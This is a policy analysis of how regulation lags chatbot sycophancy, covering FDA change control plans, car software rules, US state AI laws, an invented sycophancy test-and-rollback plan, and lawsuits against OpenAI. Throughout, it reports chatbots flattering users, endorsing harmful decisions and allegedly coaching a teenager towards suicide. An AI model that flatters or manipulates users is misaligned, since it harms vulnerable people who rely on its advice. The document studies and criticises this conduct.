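Most companies have not used this option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 2024 alone, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). Poor records may explain part of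 the difference. A review of radiology devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34 devices with plans.

There is little evidence on whether the plans make devices safer or bring improvements to patients sooner. One published case is Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans for a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared an update made under a plan with the original version on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker. The update detected 44.6% of cases, against 41.0% for the original, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the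 other patients, against 86.6%. These differences could be due to chance. The plan required the company to show that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more, which would still allow a noticeable decline.

The plans seem weakest after release. The radiology review found that the public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and stated no level of decline that would trigger retraining, although companies may have such arrangements without publishing them. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event. A chatbot that became slightly more flattering each month would be similarly hard to detect from reports of harm.

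It is also unclear whether the FDA has approved a plan for anything like a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. However, *Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a product that has such a plan and lets patients interact directly with a language model.

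### Software updates for cars

Car makers can now add functions to cars that people already own by sending software over the internet. United Nations Regulation 156, which entered into force in January 2021, covers these updates in countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. It aims to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with that approval, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021).

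Under the regulation, the manufacturer must first pass an audit of its system for managing updates, and each type of vehicle must then pass separately, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains. The manufacturer must be able to prove which software version runs on which type of vehicle, and whether an update affects the approval. Inspectors can read an identification number from the car that links its software to the rules it has to meet. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous state, according to UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System*.

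A similar number would be useful for chatbots. The company would have to change the number whenever it altered the model, the system prompt or the memory feature, and would record the number with every conversation. Investigators could then tell which version had praised a teenager's plan to stop her medication, even if the company was testing several versions on different users that day.

But the number would not make the chatbot less sycophantic. Regulation 156 can refer to other rules that say how well a car must brake or steer, whereas no comparable standard exists for sycophancy.

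### When is a model substantially modified?

US state laws on the most advanced AI models require a new report when a model changes substantially. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York has a similar law, and Illinois will apply similar duties from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

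None of this requires the state's approval, so the report need not delay an update. The difficulty is deciding which updates count as substantial modifications. SB 53 requires large developers to explain their test but lets them choose it. The Illinois law does not define "substantial" either, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer could reasonably treat a new system prompt as a minor change, even though OpenAI used one to remove much of GPT-4o's flattery.

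The reports would also contain little about sycophancy. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits that term to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the death of one user after months of bad advice would not qualify.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a better rule for when a company must reassess a model. A company that signs the code must update its risk report when it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training has changed the model's behaviour. It must also usually update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. These regular updates catch a series of small changes that each seemed too minor to report, although the report doesn't have to mention sycophancy.

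For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act borrows the idea of approving changes in advance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the company described the change in its original documents. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how detailed the description must be. The provision would rarely apply to an ordinary chatbot, which is usually not a high-risk system.

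### Regulating the company

A legislature could regulate the company instead of each model, so that it doesn't have to decide which modifications matter. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the largest AI developers. In the paper's example, the rules would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

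One way to approach this question is to compare drugs with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A chatbot is more like a bank's product in this respect, because its maker keeps changing it after people start using it.

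Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a company's size changes more slowly than its technology. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have escaped a California bill of that year that would have covered models based on their computing power. Rules that apply only to models with a known dangerous trait give developers a reason not to look for that trait. A rule that applied only to chatbots already known to flatter would likewise give developers a reason not to test for flattery.

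Their proposal addresses risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it suits sycophancy less well. They see it as an advantage that a high spending threshold exempts small companies, but it would also exempt small companion apps. A threshold based on the number of users would make more sense for sycophancy.

A regulator that supervises a company's procedures can also end up supervising only its paperwork. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, objects to laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks. It says that the three leading developers have all retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to stop them. This objection is strong against laws like SB 53 but weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan, who deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be.

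Illinois also requires an independent audit of large developers, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. A draft of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. The auditor would still mostly check whether the company had followed its own framework.

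The FDA has tried company-level regulation itself. From 2017 to 2022 it ran a pilot programme, described in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, that offered quicker reviews to software developers with good internal practices. It concluded that a full programme would need new legislation. The car rules avoid relying on a company's reputation by requiring both the company and the product to pass.

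### A hypothetical plan for a chatbot's tone

The following plan and all its figures are invented. The plan assumes that a regulator has already chosen a test of sycophancy and a judge to score it.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The approved version is sycophantic in 200 of 5,000 test conversations (4%) |
| Permitted changes | Rewording the system prompt's instructions on tone; retraining on new ratings from the same kind of paid raters |
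| Changes that need a new application | A new kind of training signal; a new use of memory; a replacement model |
| Test before release | The complete new version goes through 5,000 test conversations, and the company must show with 95% confidence that its rate is less than one percentage point above the baseline |
| Second test | The new version accepts valid corrections from users as often as the approved one |
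| Monitoring | The company scores 2,000 randomly chosen, anonymised conversations every day |
| Rollback trigger | If 110 or more of them (5.5%) are sycophantic, the company restores the last version that passed |

To pass the first test, a new version could be sycophantic in at most 217 of the 5,000 conversations, or 4.34%. That is 0.34 points above the baseline, and the allowance for sampling error adds about 0.66 points (1.645 × 0.40), bringing the total to just under the one-point limit. A version exactly as good as the approved one would fail by chance about 20% of the time. Using 10,000 conversations for each version would cut this to about 3%.

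The company must compare each new version with the original baseline. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could raise the rate from 4% to 14% in about two years without any of them failing. Afdideh and colleagues built this safeguard into a trial system for managing medical AI. One retrained model detected 70.2% of sepsis cases, above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original model. The system therefore sent it for human review.

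Daily monitoring would catch large changes quickly. If the normal rate in real conversations is also 4%, chance alone would trigger the rollback about once every four years. An update that doubled the rate to 8% would almost certainly trigger it on the first full day. A rise to 5% would have about a 16% chance of triggering it on any one day, but a 92% chance within two weeks.

### Would the plan have caught the April 2025 update?

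The plan would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update before release. It allows new ratings only from paid raters, so OpenAI would have had to apply for approval to train on users' clicks. But a more broadly worded plan, permitting "retraining on human feedback", would have let OpenAI train on clicks without applying.

Even a looser plan would have required OpenAI to test the finished model for sycophancy, but the test would still have needed the right questions. A test based on conversations about disputed facts might not have detected that the chatbot encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

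Monitoring would have helped least. It might have revealed the problem on the Saturday, about a day before OpenAI reached the same conclusion. It would help more with a slow increase that users did not notice.

The plan could also have delayed OpenAI's updates. The FDA aims to decide most applications for moderate-risk devices within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. OpenAI was then updating GPT-4o's personality about every 70 days. With reviews that long, OpenAI would always be waiting for permission if every update included even one change outside the plan. The plan should therefore let a company make an urgent correction before reporting it, as long as the correction reduces the harm. Otherwise, OpenAI might have had to wait for approval before rewriting the system prompt that Sunday night.

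Most places have no approval process to attach such a plan to. New York's attorney general might instead issue a regulation that accepts a published plan, together with records showing that the company followed it, as evidence that the company complied with the ban on flattering minors.

### General-purpose and open-weight models

Fibresolve has only one use, so the FDA can tell whether a change keeps the software within it. The FDA can also tell how well the software works, because surgical samples were available for 94.7% of the patients in the comparison. A general-purpose chatbot helps people with homework, grief and business plans, and a warm reply that is right for someone grieving may be wrong for someone about to invest his savings. A plan for the chatbot's tone would need separate baselines for several kinds of conversation, and users would keep introducing new kinds.

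A plan would also stop applying if the whole model were replaced. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an FDA plan does not allow "unrestricted model replacement". A chatbot company that releases a new model every few months would need a new baseline each time. The regulator could keep the same test and limits, so the company would not have to negotiate a new plan from the beginning. Somebody would still have to check each new model.

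Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because anyone can download and change them. The developer cannot see later conversations or withdraw other people's copies, so neither the daily monitoring nor the rollback would work. The duty would have to fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, as it does in New York. An operator that builds a companion app on an open model controls the system prompt, can retrain its own copy and can go back to an earlier version. Any such plan would still not cover someone who retrains an open model at home so that it praises them.

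## Can existing law act sooner, and is it better to wait?

Existing law let people act against a chatbot company well before the new statutes took effect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI 137 days after he died by suicide in April 2025. New York's ban on flattering minors, by contrast, starts 616 days after the GPT-4o update. But filing a lawsuit is much quicker than winning one, and by December 2026 the Raines' case had apparently not reached trial. Eight states had only just begun cases of their own.

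An existing law skips three of the five intervals in regulatory lag because it needs no enactment, new detailed rules or compliance period. Recognition and enforcement still take time, and enforcement can take longer than under a new law because a court must first decide how rules written for other products apply to a chatbot.

### A federal inquiry and a letter from 42 attorneys general

On 11 September 2025, 139 days after the GPT-4o update, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children and how they made money from engagement. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it could compel answers but could not require changes to products.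 After sending similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, the FTC took 45 months to publish its report. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. By then OpenAI would have released about 20 more updates if it kept to its earlier rate of one every ten weeks.

State attorneys general made more direct demands. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) reports that 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety in August 2025. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, sent 13 companies a second letter, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". It cited OpenAI's account of the April update to explain how training on thumbs-up clicks can produce flattery.

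The attorneys general argued in their letter that such outputs might already be illegal. State laws prohibit defective products and deceptive practices, protect children's privacy, and require companies to warn users of risks. The attorneys general made 16 demands and gave the companies 38 days to commit to them. The demands included testing models for sycophancy before release, recalling any model whose dangerous outputs the companies could not stop, keeping revenue targets out of safety decisions, and notifying users who had seen harmful replies.

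Some of the letter was too broad to enforce. It defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include an ordinary mistake about a train time. It also did not oblige anyone to do anything. It was probably most useful legally as a warning, since a company that received it could hardly claim later that it had not known about the risk. Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI 309 days later had signed it.

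In a guide written with former federal officials, the privacy group EPIC argues that regulators can use existing consumer protection and privacy law against dangerous chatbots without waiting for legislators. But EPIC also promotes a model bill on chatbots that would set clear rules on liability, so it evidently does not think existing law is enough.

### The Raine case

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the Raines' suit, filed on 26 August 2025, as the first of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Adam died two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so the case concerns the model's general behaviour, not the fault OpenAI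 fixed that April.

Other families filed similar suits, and the courts grouped them to avoid deciding the same questions repeatedly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Six months later the new judge approved the families' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, 462 days after the Raines filed theirs.

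The cases depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under strict product liability, a company pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The families say ChatGPT is defective because its design favours emotional intimacy over safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which strict liability would not apply. The families could still claim negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

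A win for the families would help later claimants too, because a ruling that a chatbot is a product would apply to a new model as easily as to GPT-4o. It would do less for someone whose chatbot merely gave him bad advice. Few people would spend years in court over a failed business plan, and a lawyer paid from the damages would have little reason to take the case.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, 537 days after the GPT-4o update, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse the company of deception (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states argue that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

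This approach avoids much of the trouble with defining flattery. A court doesn't have to decide how much praise is too much if it can compare what OpenAI said about its product with what the product did. But a company that promised nothing would be harder to sue, although state laws often prohibit unfair practices as well as deceptive ones.

Eight states are suing OpenAI for civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make it change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms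 Teens* (2026) points out.

Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children in August 2026, almost three years after the states sued it. If the states' cases against OpenAI take as long, they will end in 2029, and OpenAI will have made about 15 updates in the meantime.

| Action | Start of the count | Days to the action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
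| Raine suit | Adam Raine's death | 137 | Apparently no trial yet |
| FTC inquiry | GPT-4o update | 139 | Cannot order changes to products |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general | GPT-4o update | 228 | Not binding |
| Eight state suits | GPT-4o update | 537 | Pending |

### What has changed in the products

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT considerably since the Raines sued, though no court ordered it to. It introduced parental controls 34 days after they filed, and in August 2026 it released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The timing suggests that the Raine case hastened the parental controls. ChatGPT for Teens came out two months before the eight state suits, so they cannot have prompted it, and new state laws may have influenced it as much as litigation did.

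It is less clear how well these protections work. In October 2026 Common Sense Media said some of them did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). It also urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers. No public evidence shows that the FTC's inquiry or the letter from the attorneys general changed any chatbot, though companies may have acted on them privately.

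Character.AI made a bigger change. A mother sued its maker in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and 13 months later the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited questions from regulators as well as news reports. Again, no judge had ordered the change. Lawsuits seem to have worked mainly by making companies fear the verdict, and that fear is greatest for companies that rely heavily on teenagers.

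The products also change while the courts deliberate. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may date from before ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These changes matter little for compensation, because a company still owes damages for harm that an old model caused, but they greatly complicate a court order about design. An order to make GPT-4o less flattering would now achieve nothing, so a judge would have to describe the behaviour that OpenAI must prevent in future models, and would face the same difficulty in defining it as New York's legislature.

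### Gaps in British law

American attorneys general can sue on behalf of everyone in their state, but people in Britain who seek compensation usually have to bring their own claims. An analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO found that few such claims would succeed. It tested existing law against four invented cases. In one, a wellbeing chatbot fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse. In another, a companion chatbot gradually reinforces a user's political opinions until he becomes more intolerant. The other two involve bad purchases and wrong legal advice.

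*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports significant gaps in all four cases it examined. Britain has no law specifically on AI, and the stronger protections in other laws often depend on conditions that a chatbot may not meet. For example, medical device rules apply only if the maker intends a medical purpose, so they probably wouldn't cover a chatbot sold for "emotional support".

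Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablets lived in Leeds and had a stroke after a chatbot praised his decision to stop taking them. He would have to show that the developer fell below the expected standard of care, but nobody has settled what that standard is for a chatbot. Data protection law would give him general information about how the company used his data, but not an explanation of why the chatbot praised his decision. The company could also argue that he should have checked with his doctor, so his trust in the chatbot, which was part of the harm, would weaken his claim.

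He could at least point to a physical injury. The user whose politics changed would find it harder to get a remedy, because the law gives no clear recourse to people whose opinions have been influenced.

The analysis relies on lawyers' predictions about invented cases, and a judge might be more generous to claimants. It also deals mainly with individuals' claims, but regulators can also act. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that breach consumer law up to 10% of their global turnover without first going to court, so it could act against a chatbot company that misled its users.

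Existing law can allow a regulator to act quickly. In February 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' personal data, with immediate effect. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and fined the company €5 million two years later. But the order relied on data protection law, which allows a company to run a very flattering chatbot if it handles personal data properly.

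### Pledges and standards

Gary Marchant, who described the growing gap between technology and law in 2011, later argued that soft law, such as guidelines, should fill it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls that 15 years earlier some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. By 2021, the United States still had no such law. Guidelines can apply across borders, and they are easier than laws to abandon if they fail.

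Marchant does not simply trust companies to behave well. He and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. The better programmes had indirect enforcement. Leading journals, for example, refuse to publish stem cell research that does not follow agreed standards. Insurers could refuse to cover a chatbot company that had not run a recognised test for sycophancy, and courts could treat an established test as part of reasonable care.

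OpenAI's record gives soft law some support. On 2 May 2025, the company promised to test new models for sycophancy. Ninety-seven days later, it released GPT-5 and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. No legislature has acted that fast. However, OpenAI chose the test and scored the results itself, and an embarrassing failure had just given it a strong reason to improve.

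Other evidence gives less reason to rely on companies' promises. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and Common Sense Media's findings cast doubt on OpenAI's promises about teenagers. Virginia's commission had already found that voluntary commitments did little to make social media safer. Nobody appears to have checked systematically whether chatbot companies kept their promises on sycophancy or mental health, so the few known cases may not be typical.

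Marchant himself doubts that companies will follow guidelines that hurt profits, such as a commitment not to manipulate people, and this is the main difficulty. They readily follow standards that make their products work together or improve their reputation. A company may therefore keep a pledge against sycophancy while flattery embarrasses it, but drop the pledge if flattery becomes profitable. Consumer law can make the pledge somewhat harder to abandon, because a company that advertises a promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers, which is essentially what the eight states allege.

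### When waiting pays

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks governments should often let regulation lag behind AI. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A mining company that leases land can dig now or wait to see whether copper prices rise. The right to wait is worth money because the company can avoid digging an unprofitable mine. A legislature likewise has an option to regulate, and it loses part of that option's value if it acts before it understands the problem.

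Rinehart looks to existing law to protect people in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection and product recall powers. His argument depends partly on how well existing law works, and the British analysis suggests that this varies a good deal between countries.

An example with invented figures illustrates when it is better to wait. A legislature is considering a ban on a chatbot feature that has a 40% chance of seriously and permanently injuring some users and a 60% chance of being harmless. The ban would cost $40 million a year in compliance and lost benefits, and would prevent all the injuries. The legislature values preventing each injury at $10 million, and will know within a year whether the feature is harmful. It compares costs and benefits over five years, and a ban passed now would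 be too hard to repeal in that time.

If the feature is harmful and injures ten people a year, the injuries cost $100 million a year. The expected net benefit of each policy is then

Ban now: 5 × (0.4 × 100 − 40) = $0

Wait a year, then ban if harmful: 0.4 × 4 × (100 − 40) = $96 million

Waiting is better because it avoids the 60% chance of a useless ban staying in place for five years. If the feature injured more people, banning it now would be better.

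| People injured each year if the feature is harmful | Ban now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $96 million |
| 20 | $200 million | $256 million |
| 40 | $600 million | $576 million |

Above the break-even point of 34 injuries a year, the injuries during the year of waiting outweigh the risk of a useless ban. There is much less reason to hurry when a company can put the harm right later, for example by refunding a bad purchase.

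The estimate favours waiting partly because it assumes the evidence will arrive within a year. If the evidence took three years, waiting would be worth $128 million at 20 injuries a year, less than the $200 million from an immediate ban. Research on infinite scroll took far longer than that, and companies hold much of the data on chatbots.

The other is that the ban is hard to repeal. If the legislature could drop it after a year at no cost, banning now would be worth $96 million at ten injuries a year, the same as waiting, and more than waiting at any higher rate. So in this example, waiting has option value only because a mistaken ban is hard to undo. Rinehart's argument is therefore strong against a permanent statute that names a training technique, but much weaker against a rule that an agency can withdraw.

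Events since Rinehart wrote in February 2025 support both waiting and acting. Researchers have learned things that might have changed a rule, such as Conlon and Schwardmann's surprising finding that an ordinary chatbot can reduce disagreement. But Rinehart wanted governments to wait to see where problems arise, and by December 2025 the attorneys general could list several deaths and hospitalisations in which chatbots had reportedly played a part. These reports do not show how often chatbots cause such harm, and the choice between acting and waiting depends heavily on how often they do.

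### Making the company wait

A government can also close the gap by delaying new products. If a company must test a model for sycophancy before release, the company bears the delay instead of the people its model might harm, and nobody outside the trials uses a model that the tests find faulty. The attorneys general asked for such tests in their December letter, saying that residents should not serve as "guinea pigs" for new applications. They also wanted companies to publish the results before each launch and let independent researchers examine models in advance.

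Most updates presumably make a chatbot more useful, so delaying them deprives users of some benefit. Suppose an ordinary update gives users one unit of extra benefit a day. One update in 20 is bad and does ten units of harm a day, and the test catches half of the bad ones. If every update is held for 14 days, users lose 266 units of benefit from the 19 good updates in each 20 (19 × 14). If users would notice a bad update and the company would withdraw it after four days, as with GPT-4o, the test prevents only 20 units of harm on average (0.5 × 10 × 4). If the fault would otherwise last the full 70 days until the next update, the test prevents 350 units.

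A long delay is therefore worthwhile mainly for faults that users would not notice quickly. A one-day automated test costs 19 units, so it would be barely worth running for a fault like the one in April 2025. Regulators could require the short test for every update and a longer trial only for a new model or a new kind of training signal.

The users harmed by a delay are hard to identify. Critics of drug regulation have made this point since the 1970s, when some medicines reached American patients years after they reached British patients. People who die waiting for a good drug seldom know it existed, so they are less able to complain than people harmed by a bad one. If a chatbot update improved how the model responds to someone in crisis, holding it back for two weeks would likewise leave people with the worse version.

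Competition makes it hard for a company to delay a release voluntarily, which is a good reason to impose the same test on everyone in a market. But a uniform test can favour large companies. If it cost $200,000 per release, five releases a year would cost $1 million, which OpenAI could easily afford but the maker of a small companion app might not. A published automated test that any company could run cheaply would reduce this problem.

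Companies might also respond by combining more changes into fewer updates, so that they run fewer tests. That could hide faults until late in the process, as happened with GPT-4o.

A duty to test would achieve little if managers could overrule the result, as OpenAI's managers overruled their expert testers in April 2025. The attorneys general addressed this problem when they demanded that companies separate revenue from safety decisions, but an outsider would struggle to check who influenced a decision inside a company. It would be easier to enforce a rule against launching a model that scores worse than its predecessor on a published test by more than a fixed margin.
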